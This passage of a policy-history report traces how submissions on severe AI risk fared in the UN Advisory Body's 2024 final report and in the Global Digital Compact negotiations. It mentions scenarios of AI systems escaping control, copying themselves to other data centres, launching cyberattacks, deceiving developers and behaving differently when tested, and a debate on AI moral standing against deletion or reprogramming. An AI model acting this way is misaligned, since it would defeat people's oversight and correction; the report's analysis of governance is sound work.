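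They therefore asked the Advisory Body to remove "responsible sharing of open-source models" from function 5, which concerned international cooperation on talent, data and computing power. They called its inclusion premature because the Advisory Body had acknowledged in paragraph 17 of the same report that the safety of open models was still under debate. They proposed "selective openness" instead, in which the public could use safe AI services without having the models' weights.

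This would reduce the risk of misuse, but it has a drawback that the signatories did not discuss. A country that can only use a company's service still depends on that company, which could raise the price or withdraw access. The Advisory Body was interested in open models partly because they might reduce the control that a few companies and wealthy states have over AI.

### Preparing for a crisis

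Function 6 included coordinating the response to an emergency, and the signatories wanted states to prepare for one. They recommended exercises in which representatives of states and other organisations act out a crisis, and gave three examples. In the first, an open model turns out to pose a biosecurity risk. In the second, a system departs from its intended behaviour and launches cyberattacks or copies itself to other data centres. In the third, models show signs of moral standing and the public demands swift legislation.

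They also proposed conditional commitments, in which states agree on what each will do if AI systems pass certain thresholds of capability or computing power. Possible responses included coordinated pauses in development, agreed limits on deployment, and strict international oversight of supply chains and safety testing. The signatories wanted states to explore the option of a pause before they needed one but, unlike the Future of Life Institute in its open letter a year earlier, did not call for an immediate pause.

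The proposal was meant to prevent a dangerous race. A state that promises to pause only if the others do risks much less than one that pauses alone, which may fall behind its rivals. Agreement may also be easier before anyone knows which country will reach a threshold first. The proposal nearly answers the Advisory Body's question about what should trigger a red line.

Verification is the weak point, because each state would need to know whether the others had passed a threshold and paused. The Advisory Body expected verification schemes to take more than three years. States would also have to agree on the thresholds, and the signatories gave no figures for them.

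### AI systems that might have moral standing

Much of the input concerns the moral standing of AI systems, which the interim report did not mention. A being has moral standing if its interests matter for their own sake, as most people think is true of humans and many animals. The signatories argued that some future AI systems might have moral standing because they might be conscious, sentient (able to feel pleasure or pain) or agents in a morally relevant sense.

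The signatories' smallest request was to reword the first guiding principle, that AI should be governed "inclusively, by and for the benefit of all". Infants, future people and animals cannot take part in governance, so a reader could take "all" to exclude them. The signatories preferred "inclusively and for the benefit of all", followed by a sentence about those who cannot participate, including some possible future AI systems.

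They cited two surveys as evidence that experts take the possibility seriously. Only 9.69% of philosophers of mind rejected consciousness in future AI systems, and only 3.03% of consciousness scientists denied that present or future machines could have it. These figures support keeping the question open, but they do not show that most respondents expected conscious AI, since those who did not reject the idea may have been unsure.

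The signatories wanted governments to arrange for advanced AI systems to be evaluated for markers of consciousness, sentience and agency, and to consider the systems' welfare once there was a realistic chance that it mattered. Companies might unknowingly create systems whose welfare matters and might have economic reasons to treat them as mere tools, which could quickly cause suffering on a large scale. Existing institutions might also struggle to decide whether an AI system could be a legal person or a citizen. The signatories thought the world might even need international restrictions on which types of AI systems people may create.

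The signatories acknowledged a conflict with their other aims. Preventing an autonomous system from harming people may require developers to monitor, restrict, reprogram or delete it. If the system had moral standing, some of these measures could violate rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They asked for governance to "explore options" for avoiding the conflict but did not suggest any.

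The Advisory Body had planned "deep dives" on subjects including open source, finance, standards, intellectual property, human rights and the future of work. Lastly, the signatories asked it to add existential risk and AI systems with moral standing. The request on moral standing is a particularly good test of their influence, because probably very few others made it.

### Joanna Bryson's objections

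Bryson thought the interim report had almost the opposite fault, because parts of it treated AI like "a monster from space", and she wanted the Advisory Body to correct this. In *AI Is Not a Unitary Actor*, written with Barbora Bromová, a master's student at the Hertie School in Berlin, she described AI as a set of software techniques and digital services. In her view, it therefore makes no sense to ask what "AI" will do or to look for a single way to govern it.

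Bryson wanted the report to attribute legal and moral agency consistently to the people and companies that develop, sell and use AI systems. She rejected the idea that liability for AI is unclear. She argued that whoever sold a harmful product is responsible unless they can prove that someone misused it, and that a company that deploys a system remains liable to its customers even if it can recover the cost from a supplier.

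Bryson also asked the Advisory Body to delete its statement that the science of AI is at an early stage, which she called misinformation. She argued that portraying AI as unknowable helps those who want to avoid regulation. Governments need to know how a company made and tested its product, and they can require the company to document this.

She accepted the need for binding rules but asked the Advisory Body not to endorse the claim that AI is an existential threat. Governments address known harms, she wrote, so it is normal for regulation to lag behind a technology. She wanted AI governance to prevent failures such as Britain's Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of innocent people, and the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Large language models had not caused harm on that scale, she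 wrote.

Her edit to paragraph 70 replaces "rogue AI" with a system that temporarily escapes control. She suggested that this arguably happens already in airline pricing anomalies and "flash crashes" (sudden falls in financial markets), and that people had so far resolved such problems quickly. She called the emergency capacity with off-switches "silly but mostly harmless" and monitoring and verification "essential!".

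Bryson's point about documentation is somewhat persuasive. Regulators approve medicines that nobody fully understands, because trials show what the medicines do. But a trial is informative only if the product behaves the same way afterwards, and an AI system might not if it can detect that it is being tested. Flash crashes are a poor guide to the signatories' scenario of a system that copies itself to other data centres. Exchanges can stop trading because they control the market's computers, but no single organisation would control all the computers in that scenario.

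### Where the two submissions disagree

The two submissions ask for opposite changes to several passages:

| Subject | The 17 researchers | Bryson |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threat | Discuss it directly and at length | Do not embrace the claim |
| Rogue AI | Prepare through simulations and conditional commitments | Describe it as temporary, with flash crashes as examples |
| Scientific uncertainty | A reason to take precautions early | Overstated, and convenient for opponents of regulation |
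| Global measures | Coordinated pauses and limits on deployment may be necessary | Seek global consensus only where it is truly required, as for a wealth tax |

Bryson's claim that AI is not an actor explains less of this disagreement than her title suggests. A nuclear reactor can melt down without being an actor. The signatories could have described each of their scenarios as a company losing control of its product, and the danger would have been the same. They also did not deny that developers are responsible for what they build.

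Their views on moral standing are also partly compatible. A dog's interests matter, but its owner pays for the damage it does. Similarly, an AI system could deserve protection while its developer remained liable for it. The views would conflict if governments recognised AI systems as legal persons, because companies might then try to shift the blame onto their products.

The main disagreement is about when governments should act. Bryson would have them respond to known harms, supported by product rules and liability. Liability works when victims can sue and the company can pay, so it offers little protection against a disaster that kills most people. The signatories would have governments act earlier, but this might mean imposing expensive restrictions to prevent something that was never going to happen. The choice depends heavily on how likely an irreversible disaster is, and neither submission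 gives an estimate.

They also differ on how uniform the rules should be. A coordinated pause would need the support of every country with leading developers. Bryson wanted countries to keep different laws, and asked the Advisory Body to replace "universal" participation with "the widest possible". She called global consensus on many of the report's values an unnecessary violence against sovereignty. She also thought too much of the text served large technology companies.

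### Apollo Research's observatory

Apollo Research's *Interim Report* (2024), dated 30 March, is more practical than either submission. Apollo is a non-profit that tests whether AI systems can evade human control, for example by deceiving their users or developers. It asked for a UN AI Observatory with three tasks.

The first was to advance the "science of evaluations", partly through a yearly research conference. Apollo warned that existing tests were immature, so relying on them too heavily could lead companies to release unsafe systems. Researchers needed to establish whether a test measures what it is supposed to and gives repeatable results, and to study how a system's risks change after release. If a developer gives a chatbot internet access, for instance, its earlier test results may no longer apply.

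The observatory's second task would be to connect national AI safety institutes through a protected communication channel. Apollo doubted that all countries would have robust enough testing within five years, and wanted those without enough local talent to benefit from work done elsewhere. Shared information would also make it harder for companies to exploit differences between countries, such as different definitions of a "substantial change" that requires a new test. The interim report had already suggested a network of safety institutes, so a later UN text in favour of one would be weak evidence of Apollo's influence.

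The third task was to run an international database of harms, incidents and near misses. Companies and national databases would supply the reports, and researchers could receive bounties for finding problems, as they do in cybersecurity. The observatory could also set up secure channels for whistleblowers if states consented. If a system caused serious harm in one region, the observatory could help coordinate its rapid withdrawal elsewhere. Patterns in the data might eventually lead to clearer red lines, and Apollo hoped this work would contribute to an international treaty on AI.

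These proposals develop several that the Simon Institute made in 2023, particularly on incident reports and whistleblowers. Apollo listed loss of control, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, among the dangerous capabilities that evaluators should test for. It mentioned "catastrophic vulnerabilities" but did not discuss extinction. Apollo had an interest in the outcome, since more international support for evaluations would increase demand for its expertise.

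Apollo would base red lines on accumulated evidence, whereas the 17 researchers wanted states to agree on thresholds in advance. Apollo's approach is closer to Bryson's preference for known harms, although near misses could reveal some dangers before anyone is hurt. But Bryson objected to the word "observatory" because she thought it implied that technology, like the stars, was beyond human control. Apollo did explain the name by referring to astronomy and meteorology.

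### Other inputs and missing organisations

Many other organisations were mainly concerned with issues other than severe risk. AlgorithmWatch's *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024) criticises the interim report for drawing a "false balance" between risks and opportunities. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, wanted the Advisory Body to repeat earlier UN recommendations to ban AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and to impose moratoriums on the sale and use of systems that pose a high risk to human rights.

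A moratorium of this kind would stop people from selling or using particular systems because of their effects on human rights, whereas the coordinated pause that the 17 researchers had in mind would stop the development of more capable systems because of what they might do. A government could adopt either without the other.

The OECD (2024) also commented on the interim report. So did the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, in *PAI’s Response to the UN’s Governing AI for Humanity Interim Report*. The post *Have your say on the future of AI regulation* links to responses from Responsible AI UK, the free-expression group Article 19 and the Simon Institute, but does not describe what the Simon Institute asked for on severe risk.

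No published input to this consultation has been found from the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, The Future Society or the Centre for the Governance of AI. They may have sent comments, because the UN did not promise to publish every submission. The Future of Life Institute also had a connection to the Advisory Body through its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who was a member in a personal capacity.

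## What the Advisory Body's final report accepted, September 2024

The Advisory Body launched its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before states adopted the Global Digital Compact, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) news item *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*. The Advisory Body discussed the risk of loss of control less directly than it had in its interim report, but wrote more about what might one day justify an international agency with real powers. It met few of the requests on severe risk, and those only in a weakened form.

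The 39 members came from 33 countries, and the Secretary-General chose them from over 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. Several members, including co-chair James Manyika of Google and Mira Murati of OpenAI, worked for leading AI companies.

### Seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body recommended:

- an international scientific panel, which would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, quarterly digests on AI and development, and extra reports when new risks emerged
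- a policy dialogue twice a year, where governments could also choose to share information about serious AI incidents
- an AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and of standards for evaluating AI systems, and to find gaps
- a network of UN-affiliated centres offering training, computing power and data
- a global fund for AI, at an estimated $350 million to $1 billion a year including contributions in kind
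- a global framework for AI training data, with common definitions, standards on where data comes from, and model agreements for sharing it
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the rest.

The network, the fund and the data framework are mainly meant to spread AI's benefits. None of the seven recommendations would give anyone the power to inspect a laboratory, stop a project or make a company report an accident.

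### Severe risk in the final report

The Advisory Body again classified risks by who or what could be harmed. Its new box groups them under individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment, and adds items such as loneliness, the escalation of conflicts and intellectual property. Existential risk is still missing, although the 17 researchers who wrote through the Global Priorities Institute had complained about its absence from the earlier box. The new box also omits loss of control, in the sense of a system that people cannot correct or shut down. It lists "loss of human autonomy", but as a harm to individuals, alongside surveillance and manipulation.

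Classifying risks by who is vulnerable works poorly for extinction, because a disaster that killed everyone would not single out any group. It does help to find groups that policymakers overlook, and the Advisory Body used it well in a separate box on children.

The Advisory Body wrote that nobody understands AI well enough to control its outputs fully or predict how it will develop. This description covers both a chatbot that gives unpredictable answers and a system that escapes its developers. The Advisory Body argued that this lack of understanding justifies global governance, because the resulting harms could cross borders, and holding decision-makers responsible when they deploy systems they do not understand. The final report omits the interim report's warning about "rogue AI" and its proposal for internationally maintained off-switches.

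The Advisory Body was firmest about weapons. It wrote that AI should not make decisions to kill, and urged states to act on calls to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It was much more tentative about banning systems that nobody could control. It suggested in a footnote that the policy dialogue could host a debate on stricter rules, which might include prohibiting the development of "uncontainable or uncontrollable AI systems".

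### The expert survey

At the Advisory Body's request, the office of the UN technology envoy surveyed experts on AI risk from 13 to 25 May 2024. It invited people from its own and the Advisory Body's networks, then used referrals to reach regions with fewer respondents. It received 348 responses from people in 68 countries. About half of the respondents were nationals of countries in the UN's Western European and Others Group, which includes the United States. Of all respondents, 127 reported technical expertise in training or developing AI.

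The office asked how concerned they were that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months. Respondents used a five-point scale, first for harms overall and then for 14 examples. Overall, 71% were concerned or very concerned, and half had become more concerned in the previous three months. The results for some of the examples were:

| Type of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
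|---|---|
| Damage to the integrity of information | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from control over AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | about 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | about 38% |

The survey came closest to measuring concern about loss of control in its question about unintended autonomous actions, which excluded autonomous weapons. The question's examples were people losing control of autonomous agents and agents deceiving or manipulating people. Unintended autonomous actions and unintended interactions among AI systems were the only items that concerned fewer than half of respondents.

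Respondents from outside the Western group were more concerned about unintended autonomous actions than those within it, averaging 3.28 out of 5 compared with 2.95, one of the largest regional gaps in the survey. This is some evidence against the view that loss of control worries mainly people in rich countries, although the sample was not random and the difference is only a third of a point.

The survey provides little information about existential risk, because the office did not ask about extinction and asked only about the next 18 months. Someone who expected a catastrophe in 2040 could truthfully have answered "not concerned". The 17 researchers had written about a threat in "the coming decades", and the results neither support nor contradict them. The deadline for comments on the interim report had passed six weeks before the survey began, so the office could have added a question about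 the longer term.

The Advisory Body pointed out one sign of concern about more autonomous systems. Among respondents who were very concerned about unintended harms, one in six expected AI agents to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk by 2025. Judging by the published percentages, that was at most about 16 people.

### An agency, but not yet

The Advisory Body's terms of reference had invited it to consider detailed recommendations for a new international AI agency, but it decided against recommending one. It wrote that its consultations had shown that the case for an agency with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and that states had little appetite for an expensive new organisation. According to its summary of the feedback, states would first need to take on treaty obligations for such an agency to enforce.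 Some of those consulted wanted more, including a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

The Advisory Body also doubted that existing agencies were good models. The IAEA can monitor nuclear energy because the materials are specific and unevenly distributed, and governments control much of the infrastructure. AI has many more uses, and the most capable systems are spread across companies and countries. The Advisory Body also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would not be expensive to build or difficult to hide.

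The comparison with nuclear energy is probably stronger for advanced AI than this suggests. The Advisory Body observed in another footnote that a given AI system becomes cheaper over time, while the most advanced systems become more expensive and are "arguably the most important to control". A data centre large enough to train such a system is costly and hard to hide, so inspectors might be able to monitor the largest training projects, though not every use of AI.

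The Advisory Body described three developments that might lead states to reconsider:

- the prospect that someone will develop uncontrollable or uncontainable AI
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which it said were absent from the systems of 2024.

A future agency could then set safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states meet their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. Until then, the Advisory Body wanted experts to follow developments and the scientific panel to commission research on the question.

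These thresholds are too vague to work as triggers. The Advisory Body believed that nobody could fully control AI's outputs in 2024, so some readers might think the world had already reached the first threshold. Others might wait for a disaster before agreeing that it had. The Advisory Body did not say who would decide whether a threshold had been crossed, and left any formal process to states.

The Advisory Body warned that if the world waits for a threat to emerge, "any response will come too late". In its interim report, it had estimated that enforcement and verification would take at least three years to set up, so if states started only when an uncontrollable system was in prospect, they would probably not have a working agency when they needed it. Scientific assessments could warn them earlier, but this would help only if the dangerous systems took years to arrive and states acted on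 the first signs.

### Existential risk in three versions

The 17 researchers asked the Advisory Body to replace its sentence on existential risk, so there are three versions to compare. The first is from the UN AI Advisory Body's *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), the second from the Global Priorities Institute input, and the third from the final report.

| Version | Wording | Place and context |
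|---|---|---|
| Interim report | There was concern about AI that nobody could control, and "the possibility that it could pose an existential threat to humanity" | In the chapter on risks, with a remark about debates over "whether and how to assess such threats" |
| Proposed replacement | Many experts believe that "AI will pose an existential threat to humanity" | In a new paragraph in the same chapter, followed by a case for precaution |
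| Final report | The Advisory Body had spoken with people "wary of darker futures, of division and unemployment, and even extinction" | In the executive summary and the closing discussion of institutions |

The final version is even less direct than the sentence the signatories had objected to. It attributes the fear to some of the people the Advisory Body met, and balances them with others who expected AI to bring boundless benefits. It uses the word "extinction", which is blunter than "existential threat", but puts it at the end of a list that starts with division and unemployment.

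The Advisory Body removed the remark about debates from its final report, as the signatories wanted. It wrote instead that it did not know whether the utopian or the dystopian future was more likely, and that the report focused on near-term opportunities and risks. A reader could easily conclude that extinction was outside the report's scope.

The interim report linked uncontrollable AI to the existential threat in a single sentence, but the move out of the chapter on risks separated the two. The final report mentions extinction in one place and lists uncontrollable AI in another, as a possible reason to create an agency, without explaining the connection.

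However, the executive summary adds a footnote to the word "extinction", citing a 2023 statement published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories, including many leading AI researchers and company heads, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Jaan Tallinn, a member of the Advisory Body, had signed the statement. The 17 researchers made a similar comparison but did not cite the statement, so the footnote is weak evidence of their influence.

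### The other requests

The 17 researchers' requests fared as follows:

| Request | Final report | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss existential risk directly and at length | Extinction mentioned briefly, as other people's fear | Absent |
| At least acknowledge that severe, irreversible outcomes call for more caution | Stronger institutions possible if risks become more serious | Partly adopted |
| Make precaution a guiding principle | The same five principles as before | Absent |
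| Take a more critical view of open models | Openness treated as a spectrum, with further study | Partly adopted |
| Stop promoting the sharing of open models | Open models included among the resources countries need | Absent |
| Hold crisis simulations | None proposed | Absent |
| Plan for emergencies in advance | The dialogue could build lines of communication for a crisis | Partly adopted |
| Agree on responses to capability or computing thresholds | Thresholds for considering an agency, with no commitments | Partly adopted |
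| Explore coordinated pauses | None proposed | Absent |
| Consider AI systems with moral standing | No mention | Absent |
| Hold expert sessions on existential risk and moral standing | Neither held | Absent |

**Precaution.** The interim report mentioned the precautionary principle in its main text. The final report mentions it only in a footnote, in a long list of legal instruments and principles that could support cooperation. The Advisory Body also warned about acting too late, but used that warning only to support scientific assessments and dialogue, not as a principle for every new institution. On a generous reading, the request could be considered partly adopted because of that warning.

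**Open model weights.** In a separate box on openness, the Advisory Body proposed "meaningful openness", which would vary with the use, and wanted the scientific panel to coordinate work on defining it. It also suggested workshops on the limits, "if any", of open-source approaches to the most advanced AI. This is more nuanced than the interim report. A chart shows that developers have less control over risk as a system becomes more open, but the box does not address the signatories' main argument, that publishing weights is irreversible.

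In the same box, the Advisory Body confusingly describes most open-source models as available through programming interfaces, with original weights that never change. But companies usually offer closed models through such interfaces, and this kind of access does not raise the signatories' concern about published weights.

**Emergencies and pauses.** The final report assigns the coordination of emergency responses mainly to an agency that might never be created. The signatories had asked for more preparation than the interim report offered, but the final report offers less than the interim one did. The closest match to their proposal for agreed thresholds is a suggestion that the policy dialogue start with different countries' risk thresholds and safety frameworks. States could compare thresholds there without committing to act when an AI system passed one.

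The Advisory Body came close to discussing a pause when it cited the 1975 limits on recombinant DNA research, which effectively prohibited some high-risk experiments that scientists could not be sure of containing. Biologists had paused some of this research before those limits were agreed, but the Advisory Body did not mention that pause. It did think AI research might one day need a red line like the restrictions on human cloning.

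**Moral standing.** The first guiding principle still calls for governance "by and for the benefit of all", the wording the signatories wanted to change. The Advisory Body considered some people who have little say in governance, through a box on children and a warning against passing risks on to future generations, but not animals or AI systems.

Apollo Research did slightly better with its more practical requests. The standards exchange would cover standards for evaluating AI systems and might hold a yearly summit, though the Advisory Body did not propose an observatory. Governments could voluntarily share information about incidents at the policy dialogue. This is much narrower than the database Apollo wanted, because it is voluntary and covers incidents that stretched or exceeded a state's capacity to respond, which would leave out most near misses. The report does not mention protected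 channels for whistleblowers.

Joanna Bryson got more of what she wanted on existential risk, since the Advisory Body neither endorsed the claim nor repeated the phrase "rogue AI". It also wrote that people often remain legally accountable when they automate decisions. But it kept the word "universal", which she had asked it to replace, in its fourth principle, and it still stressed how little anyone understands about AI.

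### How the Advisory Body used the comments

The Advisory Body received at least 250 written submissions (IISD gives the number as "more than 50", probably by mistake). Its evidence also included its surveys, expert sessions with more than 500 participants, and briefings with governments. In total, it consulted over 2,000 people, according to its draft slides.

The final report does not explain how the Advisory Body handled individual submissions. The annexes list consultation events and expert sessions by date, but not the written contributions. A one-page box summarises feedback on the guiding principles by type of contributor, such as governments, companies and universities, without naming any contributors. Human rights received the strongest support. The box does not mention existential risk, so readers cannot tell how many contributors raised it or whether the Advisory Body's members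 discussed it.

The comments most clearly affected the final report's treatment of data governance. According to the Advisory Body, respondents thought the interim report had not adequately explained how current practices with training data threaten rights and concentrate economic power. They asked the Body to consider how international governance could help more people use data for AI, and the final report recommends a global data framework. Governments, companies, universities and civil society had all raised data governance, so the recommendation cannot be attributed to any single submission.

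The requests on severe risk had no comparable visible effect on the final report. It uses none of the wording the 17 researchers suggested, and it does not visibly reflect their most unusual request, on moral standing. This suggests that their input had little influence, but it does not show that the members ignored it. The report needed majority support, so some members may have agreed with the researchers and been outvoted. Or they may have decided that a paragraph on extinction would make the other recommendations harder for states to accept.

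## The Global Digital Compact from first draft to adopted text, 2024

While the Advisory Body was working on its final report, diplomats were negotiating the Global Digital Compact. Their first draft already included a scientific panel on AI, a yearly dialogue and a fund. Between April and September 2024, states kept looser versions of the panel and the dialogue, dropped the fund, and removed several references to AI safety. The Simon Institute asked for red lines and a separate category for the most advanced systems, but the adopted text has neither.

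### The zero draft

The co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, made AI the last of the Compact's five objectives. The AI section of the zero draft, which Digital Watch reproduces in full, begins by recognising "new risks for humanity, some of which are yet unknown". It does not name any of them. The co-facilitators proposed:

- an International Scientific Panel on AI, which would independently assess risks and opportunities, report every six months, "as necessary, provide early warning", and help to develop shared definitions and methods of assessment
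- an annual global dialogue among experts from civil society, universities, the technical community, companies and "government AI safety institutes or other equivalent offices", which would try to make different countries' safety and risk management frameworks compatible
- a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development, to pay for data, computing power and training, with a target of $100 million in voluntary contributions at its launch in 2025.

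The draft also called on standards bodies to harmonise AI standards. It proposed a UN advisory service on digital human rights and a new office in the Secretariat to coordinate the UN's work on technology.

For people worried about severe risks, the most useful parts of the draft were probably the early warnings and the role for AI safety institutes, which a few governments had recently set up to test advanced models. A report every six months could also keep up with AI much better than the IPCC's full assessments, which take years. But the draft would not have obliged anyone to act on a warning.

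The co-facilitators presented the draft to delegations on 5 April. Ambassador Chola Milambo of Zambia said that the AI proposals reflected priorities in the General Assembly's resolution on AI, the Advisory Body's ongoing work and "inputs received", according to the automatically generated transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024). Drafters in these processes rarely say where their ideas came from. Milambo named the Advisory Body as a source, but "inputs received" could mean any of hundreds of contributions, many of them from governments.

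Uganda spoke for the G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries. The group called the AI proposals "a good basis" and wanted equal participation by all countries, a leading role for the UN, more technology transfer, and attention to AI's effects on jobs. Some speakers feared that the new bodies would duplicate existing ones, and some asked what the fund would add and who would pay for it. The co-facilitators accepted written comments until 18 April.

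### The Simon Institute's response

The Simon Institute wrote a seven-page response to the zero draft. *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists the response's main points but gives little of the reasoning behind them. The post's author calls the summary "imperfect".

The institute praised the co-facilitators for covering many topics and making ambitious, precise commitments. It liked that they went beyond vague principles to propose four new bodies or mechanisms (presumably the panel, the dialogue, the fund and the coordinating office), and that they tried to strengthen existing bodies and avoid overlap.

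The institute thought the Compact could become a "regime complex" for AI. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, use this term for a set of institutions that each govern part of a subject, and they consider this more likely than a single institution for all of AI. The institute identified four gaps that states would need to fill first.

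**Narrow and advanced AI.** The institute wanted the Compact to acknowledge that AI is not a single technology and to distinguish narrow AI from advanced AI. A narrow system does one kind of task, such as recognising crop diseases in photographs. The institute argued that the distinction would let states balance safety with wider access to AI and its benefits.

This request was sensible because the text needed the support of developing countries. If "AI" means everything from a farming app to the most capable general-purpose model, a government that wants the app has a reason to resist any restriction on AI. With two categories, states could put strict rules on the few companies that train the most advanced models and leave nearly everyone else alone.

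However, a special category for advanced AI would be hard to define. The most advanced model of one year may be ordinary two years later, so any fixed definition would soon be out of date. Some narrow systems are also dangerous. A program that only designs proteins could never escape human control, but it might help someone make a toxin. Developing countries might also have suspected that the category was a way to keep the best systems from them.

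The institute asked states to agree on red lines, which it defined as thresholds that would pose unacceptable risks if exceeded. The post gives no examples. A threshold might be a capability, such as a system copying itself to other computers without permission. The red line would then apply regardless of the system's intended use. The 17 researchers who wrote to the Advisory Body had made a similar request a few weeks earlier and suggested responses such as a coordinated pause.

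States could hardly have agreed on specific thresholds, because the summit was less than six months away and the science of testing AI models was immature. They could more easily have promised to negotiate red lines later, or asked the new panel to study possible thresholds. They did something similar with the panel itself, committing to create it but leaving its design for the following year.

The institute wanted the Compact to acknowledge that countries in the global South contribute significantly to the AI supply chain. For instance, people in poorer countries label much of the data used to train models and mine some of the metals in computer hardware. The request has little to do with severe risk, and may have been partly an attempt to find common ground with developing countries, which the zero draft treated mainly as recipients of technology developed elsewhere.

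The institute's last criticism was that the draft did not specify where or how the international community would make decisions about AI. This may be the most serious gap. If the panel had warned that a new model could evade its developer's control, experts could have discussed the warning at the next yearly dialogue, but the zero draft gave no body the authority to decide on a response.

### Competing requests

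AI was one of several subjects in the Compact, and delegates heard from many groups with other priorities. Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights in digital policy, welcomed the zero draft in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024). It particularly praised the co-facilitators for recognising human rights as a principle underlying every objective.

Digital justice groups were more concerned about economic power. In *The Global Digital Compact we need for people and the planet*, Gurumurthy, Chami and colleagues (2024) wanted internet governance to return to the goal of inclusive, development-oriented information societies. Late in the negotiations, an appeal on the digital justice website Bot Populi, *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook*, criticised "a human rights frame oblivious to the injustices of the digital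 economy". The first of its "non-negotiables" was international public money for digital infrastructure in the global South, from aid budgets and new sources such as a digital development tax.

Internet engineers had almost the opposite concern. The Internet Society went through the zero draft passage by passage in its *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024), looking for proposals that might affect internet governance. Vint Cerf, Tim Berners-Lee and others warned the Secretary-General in an open letter that some proposals "can be read to mandate more centralized governance", as Devex's *Who will control the internet* reported.

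These groups' requests could get in the way of AI safety even if none of the groups opposed it. They disagreed about how much authority the UN should have over technology, and the Simon Institute's question about where decisions on AI would be made bore directly on that dispute. If states had named the UN, they would have alarmed people who feared central control, while naming a smaller club of countries would have offended the G77.

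### The revisions

The co-facilitators issued a first revision on 15 May, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*, a second on 26 June and a third on 11 July. The new AI institutions changed in each version:

| Version | Scientific panel | Meeting on AI governance | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Reports every six months and gives early warning | Yearly, with outside experts and AI safety institutes | $100 million target |
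| First revision, 15 May | Covers all emerging technologies; no timetable or early warning | Yearly "International Contact Group" of government experts on AI safety and governance | $100 million target |
| Second revision, 26 June | AI only; yearly reports | Yearly dialogue among member states | No amount given |
| Third revision, 11 July | AI only; no timetable | Dialogue among governments and "all relevant stakeholders"; no set frequency | Secretary-General invited to develop financing options |
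| Adopted text, 22 September | AI only; no timetable; "Independent" added to its name | Dialogue among governments and "all relevant stakeholders"; no set frequency | Secretary-General to propose voluntary financing options |

The contact group in the first revision was arguably the best version for safety. It would have brought together officials responsible for AI risks every year to discuss risk management and safety frameworks. But many countries had no such officials and would have been left out, and companies, researchers and civil society would have had only a supporting role. In June the co-facilitators went back to a dialogue and dropped the government experts on AI safety from the text.

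The panel's mandate lost much of its detail over the same period. In May the co-facilitators removed the early warnings but let the panel contribute to "mitigation measures". In June they removed that role and the work on shared definitions and assessment methods, as Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* notes. The adopted Compact gives the panel a much more general task, to promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments".

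The most direct cut to safety language came in July. The second revision would have committed states to supporting "interoperable norms, safety standards as well as risk management". The third, United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), instead commits them to sharing best practices and promoting "common understanding". The co-facilitators also removed a promise of yearly dialogues and made the one link between the two new bodies optional, by saying that the panel's work "could" inform the dialogue. The adopted text omits this link.

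The drafts don't show which delegations asked for each change. But the co-facilitators put the July version under a "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects before a deadline, so they had a strong reason to remove anything that might provoke an objection. More than ten states objected anyway, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*.

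Russia submitted an amendment to the Pact for the Future at the opening of the summit, but the General Assembly adopted the Pact and the annexed Compact without a vote, according to its official record of *The Pact for the Future* (2024). The South Centre later wrote in *Global Digital Compact Charting a New Era in Digital Governance* (2025) that consensus had been hard to reach.

Subjects other than safety also lost concrete commitments. The zero draft set targets of basic digital skills for 80% of people and an internet connection of at least 10 megabits per second for everyone. The adopted Compact has "maximum coverage" and "sufficient speeds" instead. States reduced the proposed advisory service on digital human rights to an acknowledgement of work that the UN's human rights office was already doing. They also dropped the $100 million fund, which had no particular connection to safety.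 The cuts in the AI section are therefore not all evidence of hostility to concerns about AI risk.

The G77 is an example of successful pressure in these negotiations. On 5 April it asked for equal participation by all countries in AI governance and for attention to AI's effects on employment. Both were in the AI section by 15 May. It also wanted "means of implementation" for developing countries, such as money and technology, to apply to every objective, and the adopted Compact has a new principle on this. Others may have asked for the same changes, since several speakers raised the social effects of AI, but the G77's specific comments at least came shortly before matching edits.

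Even the G77 did not get everything it asked for. It wanted the UN to lead on AI, but the description of the UN's role changed from "central" in the zero draft to "vital", then "critical", and finally "important". The G77 had also complained about the phrase "mutually agreed terms", which lets a technology's owner refuse to transfer it, but the phrase remained in the adopted text.

### Risk and safety in the adopted text

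Neither the zero draft nor the adopted Compact contains the words "catastrophic", "existential", "loss of control" or "red line", so the negotiators did not take them out. The co-facilitators had already left existential risk out of their 2023 letter to states. This finding covers only the Compact, not the rest of the Pact for the Future, which is a separate and longer text.

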